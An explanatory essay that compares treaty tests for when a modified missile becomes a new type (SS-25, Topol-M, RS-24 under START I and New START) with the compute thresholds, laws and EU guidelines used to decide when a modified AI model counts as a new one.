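The rule for measuring the first stage also unexpectedly enlarged the difference in length. The stage's length changed by less than one percent by the ordinary measure, from 8.10 m to 8.04 m. By the rule's narrower measure, which was meant to stop owners from lengthening a stage with a longer nozzle, it changed by almost seven percent.

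Podvig thinks the close fit was deliberate. He writes that the negotiators designed the definition so that the Topol-M could pass as a variant of the SS-25, though he does not consider it one. This is possible, because Soviet engineers began work on the missile around 1989, two years before the signing. But the designers may instead have fitted the missile to the definition. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Topol-M intercontinental ballistic missile*, they intended it to comply with arms control agreements, and they had more than three years between the signing and the first flight to adjust it. Podvig cites no negotiating record that would show which explanation is right.

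As a variant of the SS-25, the Topol-M was also counted as carrying one warhead. This mattered little to Russia in 1993, because it had signed START II that year, which would have banned ICBMs with multiple warheads, and it planned to use the single-warhead Topol-M to help replace the SS-18. But START II never took effect, and Russia built the Topol-M much more slowly than planned. In 1998 the commander of the missile forces promised 20 to 30 a year, rising to 30 or 40, but only 40 were in service by the end of 2004. With four warheads each, those missiles could have carried 160 warheads instead of 40.

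The Topol-M could probably have carried several warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2000 that it had room for at least three and perhaps six. But START I did not let a side raise the number of warheads counted for an existing type. After a Russian test in November 2005, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Future of Russia's Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Force Clarified* suggested that Russia might need a treaty amendment before it could put several warheads on the missile, but Russia chose a different solution.

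### The RS-24 and the choice of baseline

On 29 May 2007 Russia launched a missile it called the RS-24, later known as the Yars, from a mobile launcher at Plesetsk. Podvig reported that it was a Topol-M with a new front section for up to six warheads, but Russia presented it as a new missile.

The RS-24's status mattered even before deployment, because START I also prohibited flight-testing a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number counted for its type. If the RS-24 was a variant of the SS-25, its limit was one, and any test with more than one warhead broke the treaty. If it was a new type, the SS-25's limit did not apply. The United States was still checking that limit when the RS-24 first flew. Six days earlier, American officials had noted a Russian demonstration at a missile base, held to help confirm that SS-25s carried no more than their permitted number, in the Joint Compliance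 and Inspection Commission's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

Whether the RS-24 could qualify as new depended on which missile it had to differ from. It apparently shared the Topol-M's dimensions, so its first stage would already differ enough from the SS-25's. To qualify as new compared with the SS-25, it would then need a throw-weight of 1,210 kg, less than one percent above the Topol-M's. Podvig thought this was probably achievable.

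The RS-24 was very unlikely to qualify as a new type when compared with the Topol-M. It would have needed a throw-weight of 1,452 kg, 21 percent more than the Topol-M's 1,200 kg, and a first stage about 35 cm longer or shorter. Podvig concluded that if the Topol-M was the proper baseline, the RS-24 was most likely already in violation, whatever its throw-weight.

The wording favoured Russia, because the definition mentioned only types and the Topol-M was a variant. Oddly, Russia could raise the SS-25's throw-weight by 20 percent and call the missile a variant, then raise it by another one percent and call it new. Because a fixed baseline counts earlier changes, it makes change harder for an owner to deny, but it also lets an owner claim a new type after a trivial last step.

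American officials had wanted new-type status to require significant engineering and testing. Adding 10 kg would hardly take that much work, though Russia could have replied that all the work since the SS-25 should count. The 10 kg margin was also smaller than the uncertainty in public figures. RussianSpaceWeb gives the mass of the Topol-M's warhead as 1,250 kg from one source and 1,000 to 1,200 kg from another.

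A throw-weight claim against the SS-25 also required a flight of at least 11,000 km. RussianSpaceWeb lists three RS-24 flights up to November 2008. The third ended at the Kura range on Kamchatka, and the first apparently did too. Kura is at most 8,000 km from Plesetsk by the Federation's figures, so those two flights were too short to prove the claim, however heavy the load.

### How the prototype rule postponed the answer

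While the RS-24 remained a prototype, with no more than 20 test flights and no deployed launcher, Russia could withhold its final throw-weight and warhead count. It would still have had to report the missile's size and weight. Podvig pointed out in July 2007 that Russia could wait for START I to expire in December 2009.

The United States accepted the label. On 5 December 2007 the two governments agreed on how to handle the missile in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007). Russia had converted one Topol-M test launcher for the "RS-24 ICBM prototype" by replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. It would paint a distinctive mark on the launcher and send the Americans a photograph. American monitors, who watched missiles leave the Votkinsk factory, would recognise an RS-24 canister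 by a red removable section and a four-digit number on its side.

These arrangements show how similar the two missiles were, since monitors would have had less need for paint to tell them apart if the RS-24 had been visibly bigger or smaller. The American delegation agreed that the procedures were sufficient, but the statement did not say which earlier missile the RS-24 differed from or by how much. Because the treaty defined a prototype as a missile of a new type, the United States had in effect accepted Russia's classification without publicly examining the case for it. Podvig had already noticed that Washington seemed unwilling to challenge the missile, which did not surprise him because the administration did not intend to extend the treaty.

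In November 2008 Russia flew the RS-24 with several warheads, and Russian media reported that the warheads had reached their targets. According to DefenceTalk, the commander of the missile forces, Nikolai Solovtsov, said in March 2009 that the RS-24 would carry at least four warheads, and he linked its deployment to the treaty's expiry on 5 December. His successor, Andrei Shvaichenko, said in October that deployment would start in December at Teikovo, according to Interfax's *Russia to start deploying ICBMs with multiple warheads in December* (2009).

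Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *Nuclear Notebook*, recorded that the treaty expired while its successor was still under negotiation. From then on, Russia could deploy the RS-24 with several warheads without breaking START I, whatever its throw-weight. Expiry did not retroactively legalize the 2008 test, which was permitted only if the RS-24 really was a new type. The two governments never had to decide whether it was, because Russia had not used up its 20 flights or deployed the missile before the treaty expired.

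Western analysts were less inclined to call the Yars new. CSIS notes that Russia categorises it as a distinct missile, while others class it as a modified SS-27, the American number for the Topol-M. The Yars therefore often shared the Topol-M's number even though it counted as new under the treaty. The Topol-M was a variant under the treaty but had been given a new American number.

### New START counts the warheads themselves

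The United States initially wanted to keep START I's definition of a new type in the next treaty. In August 2009, the US State Department cabled draft definitions for New START to its embassy in Moscow to pass to the Russian government. WikiLeaks later published the cable, *SFO-DIP-09-003* (2009). The draft kept all of START I's criteria for a new type, with the same percentages.

The draft also moved START I's rules on test distances into the definition, including the 11,000 km requirement for comparisons with the SS-25. The draft was one side's opening proposal, made more than seven months before the signing, so it is not evidence of the percentages in the final protocol.

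The draft counted a missile as an existing type if at least one was in service when the treaty was signed. Applying the draft's percentages to the RS-24, with the Topol-M as a baseline, would have revived the old dispute. The negotiators avoided it by listing the RS-12M (SS-25), the RS-12M2 (Topol-M) and the RS-24 separately among Russia's existing types in Article III of New START, so nobody needed to measure whether the RS-24 was new compared with the Topol-M.

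By then the classification had also lost most of its value. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains, it counted the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead. A hundred missiles carrying four warheads each counted as 400, even if START I had counted them as 800, and as 500 if the owner added a warhead to each.

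A government therefore did not have to call a missile new to add warheads, and doing so did not increase its warhead allowance. Under this system, Russia could have put four warheads on the Topol-M as long as it counted all four. Inspections became harder, because inspectors could no longer rely on one number for the whole type and had to check how many warheads a particular missile carried.

New START still distinguished between types of missile. In the treaty text reproduced by Aspenia Online (2010), canisters for one type of ICBM had to be distinguishable from those for another, and a newly built ICBM came under the treaty when it first left the factory. The distinction between types helped inspectors identify what they were looking at. A mistake about a missile's type mattered much less than under START I, where it could have changed the count for every missile of that type.

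### Weapons of a new kind

A new type still belongs to a class that the treaty covers. A bigger ICBM with different propellant remains an ICBM, so it counts towards the limits. New START used a separate term, a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm, for something that might fall outside those classes.

One example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018. It is meant to carry a nuclear warhead to a distant coast, so it could serve some of the same purposes as a long-range missile. But it travels through the sea, and both the American draft and START I defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight. Poseidon has no first stage to measure and no earlier missile from which to calculate a percentage change, so the new-type test would not apply to it whatever tolerance was chosen.

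New START already had rules for new types, but for new kinds of weapon it provided only for discussion. Under Article V, a government that thought a new kind was emerging could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to START I's commission. The other government did not have to accept limits on the weapon or stop developing it while they talked.

This became an argument against the treaty itself. In May 2019 two senior American officials, Andrea Thompson and David Trachtenberg, told the Senate that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under New START. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts wanted to extend the treaty anyway and negotiate about these weapons afterwards, since most would not enter service until the late 2020s. Others wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count the new weapons.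 The first group had the better argument on timing, because letting the treaty lapse would have removed the limits on hundreds of existing missiles without placing any on Poseidon.

The two governments extended New START for five years in February 2021, and the new weapons remained outside its limits. Two years later Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would keep observing the numerical limits.

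### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its central numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea but gave no specific answer, and in January he said he could get a better agreement that included China, according to *Рябков напомнил о необходимости привлечь Британию и Францию к переговорам по ДСНВ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

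Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have ended in August, and by then the talks had produced nothing. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), marking half a year without the treaty, reported that the United States had refused to keep the old limits and that the Russian government saw no point in making further proposals.

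Putin nevertheless said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to negotiations. On 20 October his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia had no bilateral dialogue with the United States, only occasional meetings between senior officials at international events. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Moscow had received no reply to its proposals.

The most recent attempt came in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a three-way meeting. They agreed on a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026), and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the declaration set no deadline or format for talks and did not commit them to a treaty (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said there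 were no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

China is a major obstacle to the agreement Trump wants. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so Beijing has less reason to accept limits. A shared definition of a new type would also require baseline data on Chinese missiles, and China has never taken part in the exchanges in which the United States and Russia declared theirs.

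Ryabkov said in May that a number of bilateral and multilateral arms control agreements still operated, according to Kommersant's *Сергей Рябков*. None of them replaces New START's limits on deployed warheads and launchers. Without an agreed successor treaty, the United States and Russia also have no treaty rule for deciding when a changed ICBM is a new type, and neither has to show the other a new missile before deploying it.

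## 2023 to 2026: company and legal tests for a changed AI model

When the last treaty rule on changed missiles lapsed in February 2026, AI companies had been writing rules for changed models for more than two years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy tied a model's safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. These tests take a lot of expert work, and a model changes continually during training, so Anthropic had to decide how much a model could change before its test results were out of date.

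### Effective compute and the calendar

Anthropic promised to repeat the tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even during a training run, and every three months regardless. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for new tests after a more than twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a looser aim of testing after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold threshold but lengthened the interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

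Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using an older, fixed training method, so it counts improvements in technique as well as raw computation. Suppose a company trained its last tested model with 10²⁵ FLOP and trains the next one with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a new method that gets the same result from half the computation. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times that of the last tested model, although raw compute has only doubled. This fourfold increase would have triggered new tests under the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, but not under Google DeepMind's.

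A company can't directly measure the gain from a new method, so it has to infer the gain from results. One way is to track the model's error in predicting text it has not seen before. Suppose that under the old method each doubling of compute cuts this error by five percent, so two doublings cut it by 9.75 percent. If a new model's error is 9.75 percent lower than its predecessor's, it has four times the effective compute, however little computation the company used.

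Prediction error is a poor measure of the effects of fine-tuning, which can make a model much better at a particular job, such as programming, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning may also use too little computation to register in a test based on multiples of the original amount. This is presumably why two of the three companies added an interval in months.

Anthropic's baseline in 2024 was the last model to have gone through the full set of tests, so it moved forward each time the company repeated them. This was less dangerous than a moving baseline in a treaty, because a company that passed the limit had to run more tests but had not broken a promise. It therefore had less reason than the Soviet Union to deny that anything had changed. The company also judged for itself whether it had passed the limit, and none of the three policies gave outsiders the figures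 needed to check a claimed multiple of effective compute.

Two of the companies dropped the multiples in 2025. Google DeepMind's February revision provided for regular tests of its most powerful models, and for tests of any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. OpenAI's April revision covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes in how it offered a model, if they made an earlier safety report inapplicable. These rules can catch a dangerous change that used little computation, but they depend on the company noticing the jump before it has run the full tests.

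### California and New York

California's legislature tried to set a numerical threshold for new models in law with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. If another company fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the bill treated the result as a new covered model and that company as its developer. If the fine-tuning fell below either figure, the bill treated the result as a "derivative" and still required the original developer to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm.

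The compute figure was fixed at 30 percent of the threshold for a covered model, whatever the size of the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would have been only three percent of the original training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

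A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires companies to publish information. It applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would put it above. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

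SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each of these companies therefore sets its own threshold, and two of them may lawfully treat the same change differently. The state can check whether a company follows its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the reports, but not a framework, so they do not have to disclose what test they apply.

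New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, did not define a substantially modified model either. It did address distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a more capable one. The bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

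### The European draft of April 2025

The European Union came much closer to a START-style rule, which states a baseline and a tolerance. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider of any "general-purpose" AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

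According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, developers can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Act does not specify how much modification that takes, so officials at the Commission, which enforces these duties, had to work out a test.

In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a first test for changed models. It separated "distinct models" from "model versions", much as START I separated new types from variants. A provider needed separate documentation, a training summary and a risk assessment for each distinct model, but for a version it mostly had to update the existing ones.

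Another large pre-training run to produce a new base model always resulted in a distinct model. Further training of an existing model could also produce one if it used more than a third of the compute at which a model counted as general-purpose. The draft set that level at 10²² FLOP, which made the limit about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the systemic-risk duties, officials set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁴. Both limits applied to the original provider and to downstream modifiers, the other companies and individuals who change a model after its release.

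A fixed compute limit is much stricter for large models. For a common kind of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). By that formula, the draft allowed 500 billion tokens of further training for a model with one billion parameters, but only five billion for one with 100 billion. A large developer could probably have exceeded five billion tokens in routine post-training, and would have had to document a distinct model each time.

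The draft also added the original and later training compute together. If a model was below 10²⁵ FLOP and a downstream modifier's work took the total above that level, the modifier took on the systemic-risk duties, provided it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The officials reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk before. They assumed that few or no modifications reached the 3 × 10²⁴ limit, and that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

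### The one-third rule

The European Commission published the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, on 18 July 2025. A downstream modifier now becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It also raised the general-purpose threshold to 10²³ FLOP, because the smaller models used to set the old figure had come from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers.

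OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A company that modified it would become a provider after using more than a third of that compute, or 10²³ FLOP. Further training of the whole model involves the same number of parameters, so the limit is also a third of the original tokens, or about 100 billion.

The table compares the draft with the final rule for a downstream modifier. The percentages are shares of the original training compute.

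| Original training compute | Draft limit, general duties | Draft limit, systemic-risk duties | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ (3%) | When the total passes 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ (0.3%) | When the total passes 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ (0.01%) | 3 × 10²⁴ (10%) | 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ (0.003%) | 3 × 10²⁴ (3%) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission gave several reasons for making modifiers responsible at this point. It expects a modification this large to change the model in ways that matter to regulators and to companies building on it. The modifier will probably have used a lot of new data, which raises the copyright questions that the Act's data duties address. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how someone else's training on this scale will affect that risk.

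It made the limit relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. Training on the same data takes more computation in a model with more parameters, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

That argument explains why the limit should rise with the number of parameters, but not why it should also rise with the amount of original training data, as a third of total compute does. One small model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion, counting repeats. Under the one-third rule, a modifier could train the first on 12 trillion more tokens but the second on only about 3.3 trillion. Changing a model trained on more data may also take more data, but the Commission does not make that argument.

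The Commission bases the figure of one third on its stated expectation that a modification of this size will bring a significant change. Its guidelines do not derive the figure, and they contain no experiment in which models changed significantly at 35 percent but not at 25. By contrast, the SALT II negotiators knew roughly what their satellites and radars could detect when they settled on five percent.

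### When the modifier does not know the baseline

Many developers do not publish how much computation they used to train their models. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The substitute limit is usually stricter. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model but kept the figure secret. A third of that is 2 × 10²⁵, but a modifier who cannot find out the figure must work with a limit only a sixth as high. If the modifier uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, although the same work would fall far below the limit if the developer had published the figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the number, since they can take on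 legal duties because another company kept it secret. SALT II had no comparable rule for cases in which one side kept its baseline secret.

Most modifiers will never come close to either limit. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might be. The rule covers people who modify other developers' models of this kind, but the European Commission's FAQ says it applies to them only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines describe the rule as primarily forward-looking, since modifiers may use more compute in future.

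If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties are also fairly light. It documents only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will, and include an estimate of the compute that triggered the notification.

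The final rule also leaves out a case that the draft covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the added compute is only 22 percent of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The draft would have counted the total and given that company the systemic-risk duties. Under the final text, the Commission would have to argue that the modification made a significant difference despite its size. It may be able to, because one third is only an indication, but it would have to dispute the facts with the company, whereas the draft only required adding the two compute figures.

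### The same training by the original provider

The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats all later development by or on behalf of that provider as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the result as "never a new model" and lists it among the changes from the draft.

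Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, releases it, and then trains it with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, it is still the same model. If an unrelated company does the same additional training on a copy, it becomes a new provider because it has used 67 percent of the original compute, even though the two finished models could be identical. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on one base, so they would belong to a single lifecycle, although customers know them as different products.

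SALT II and START I judged a missile by its measurements, whoever had worked on it. The European rule treats a model's original provider differently from others who modify it, which makes sense if the rule is read mainly as a way of deciding who is responsible. The original provider already has duties for as long as the model is in use. It must keep the documentation up to date, track the model's total compute, and notify the Commission if later training takes the model over 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess the risks continuously and before key decisions. Calling the provider's modified model new would therefore mostly add paperwork. Anyone else who modifies the model has no such duties unless the rule assigns them.

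The exemption matters more during the transition to the new law. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A company that keeps retraining a model from 2024 can therefore release the latest version in 2026 and still rely on the later deadline, while a competitor that has just finished a new pre-training run cannot. During these two years, providers have a reason to present a heavily changed model as an old one, much as Moscow did with the SS-25.

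It can also be unclear who modified a model, because many companies let customers fine-tune one over the internet without giving them a copy. The guidelines call for assessing such cases individually and suggest that control of the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters, is an important factor. If the original provider keeps control of the weights, the Commission may treat the customer's fine-tuning as the provider's own.

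### What counts as training compute

The Commission defines training compute in two ways, much as START I defined first-stage length in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, it also counts other computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as generating artificial training examples that are not public.

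Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to update a model and another 3 × 10²³ to generate private examples for it. The total is 4 × 10²³ under the narrow definition and 7 × 10²³ under the broad one. Under the broad definition, a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must include the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

Even the broad definition lets developers exclude the computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, the technique that New York's legislators singled out, developers may also exclude the computation used to train the more capable model. A modifier can thus transfer abilities from a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and count only the much smaller amount of computation it used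 itself.

The permitted error is large compared with the limit. Providers may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they judge the method accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The ratio of modification to original combines two such estimates. If a modifier reports 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for work on a model whose provider reports 3 × 10²⁴, the ratio is 30 percent, which is below the limit. But the true figure could be from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁴ for the modification and from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁴ for the original, so the true ratio could be from 16 to 56 percent.

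With errors of this size, the modifier is certain to have stayed within the limit only if the reported ratio is under about 18 percent, and certain to have exceeded it only if the ratio is above about 62 percent. The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the full 30 percent in opposite directions, and a company that keeps good records can make much more accurate ones. The Commission can also demand information and run its own evaluations, which neither superpower could do under SALT II. Still, a company near the limit can easily choose a reasonable estimate that puts it on the side it prefers.

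Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the degree of change needed is ultimately assessed case by case. A company below the one-third threshold therefore cannot be sure that it avoids the obligations. The guidelines are also not legally binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

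### The European rules in 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Fines can reach three percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, had taken effect on 27 July. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

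The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary, and that it may amend or withdraw them. Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose AI under 18 July 2026. This is probably an error, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

The postponed part of the Act has its own tests for change, which apply to AI systems rather than models. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may have a general-purpose model inside it. A high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" if its provider makes a change that the original compliance assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The ranking program would undergo one if its provider started selling it to universities for grading exams, but not if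 it kept learning from new applicants within limits the provider had set out in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, stresses that a change of use can also move a system into the high-risk class without any change to the technology.

The Omnibus gives providers another reason to say that a changed product is still the old one. The postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A provider can avoid the duties by selling before the deadline and keeping later changes small, so the meaning of "significantly" will be important.

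### Judging a model by its behaviour

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to tell when a modified model has become a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how far the modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. According to the European Commission (2025), it is one of six studies from work that also informed the July guidelines.

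Their approach disregards changes that leave a model's answers the same, such as storing it in a different file format or running it on different chips. They compare this to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. They also set aside better prompts, added tools and new ways of choosing among a model's answers, because these leave the model itself alone even when they improve the results. Four kinds of alteration remain:

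- fine-tuning, including distillation
- unlearning, which removes information from a model
- pruning, which removes parts of it
- quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely

Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that it should not matter whether the original provider made the change, or whether the model changed itself by learning from its users. Under the guidelines, however, who made the change is decisive.

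#### Comparing what two models can do

They prefer to compare "capability profiles", which come from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Each profile gives a model's level in four broad cognitive domains, based on how well it handles tasks of increasing difficulty. A regulator would add up the differences between the two models across the domains, treating gains and losses alike. If the total exceeded a threshold, the model would count as new. Alternatively, the regulator could use only the largest single difference.

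The invented figures below show how much depends on that choice.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Total change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | | |
| Version A | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Version B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Version C | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

If the threshold is a total change of 1.8 across all domains, versions A and C are new and B is not. If the threshold is a change of 1.0 in any single domain, only B is new. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the total because it takes every domain into account and because successive changes in the same direction add up. The total suits a law about general-purpose models, but it is less suited to a law about danger, since a regulator may care most about a version like B, which has improved sharply in one area.

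Version C has become worse at everything, but this measure counts it as just as new as A. SALT II likewise counted both increases and decreases in throw-weight, while START I counted only increases. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has become more dangerous would probably treat gains and losses separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a threshold that ignores direction would catch many easy changes that only make the model worse.

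#### Comparing individual answers

Their second method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement is weak evidence that they are similar. To correct for this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest CAPA, or chance-adjusted probability agreement, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show.

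Suppose each question has four options and both models answer 80 percent correctly. Two unrelated models would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent. When both were wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. If they agree on only 70 percent, CAPA is about 0.13. Their test scores are the same in both cases, so capability profiles could miss a change that CAPA detects.

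Conversely, an altered model's capability profile may shift a lot while most of its answers stay the same. This can happen if it answers all the easier questions as before but improves greatly at the next level of difficulty.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so even an exact copy of a model can score low. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70 percent to the right option on every question and 10 percent to each of the three wrong ones. The observed agreement between this model and an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3, which is also 0.52. CAPA is therefore zero, and a rule that classified models with low CAPA as new would count the copy as a new model. A regulator could avoid this by calculating the original model's CAPA against itself and measuring any drop from that score.

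CAPA also depends heavily on the questions. A change in one dangerous field may have little effect on the result of a broad test, while a narrow test detects the change but does not measure the rest of the model. Many companies that offer models over the internet also do not disclose the probabilities that CAPA uses. A simpler version uses only the chosen answers, but Goel and colleagues found it less useful for predicting how models behave in practice.

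#### Using simpler measures as a substitute

Testing every modified model in this way would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues considered indicators that take less work to check: the cost of the modification, the computation, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change. The Commission's one-third rule uses only computation. It therefore doesn't capture quantisation, which they classify as requiring no significant computation. Under the rule, a downstream company could store any model's numbers with four bits instead of 16 without becoming its provider, even though this may make the model noticeably worse.

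Pacchiardi and colleagues were cautious about all such indicators because fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency. One popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model. Two companies could therefore use quite different amounts of compute to produce a similar change. The researchers concluded that setting a sound threshold for an indicator requires experiments on each common method.

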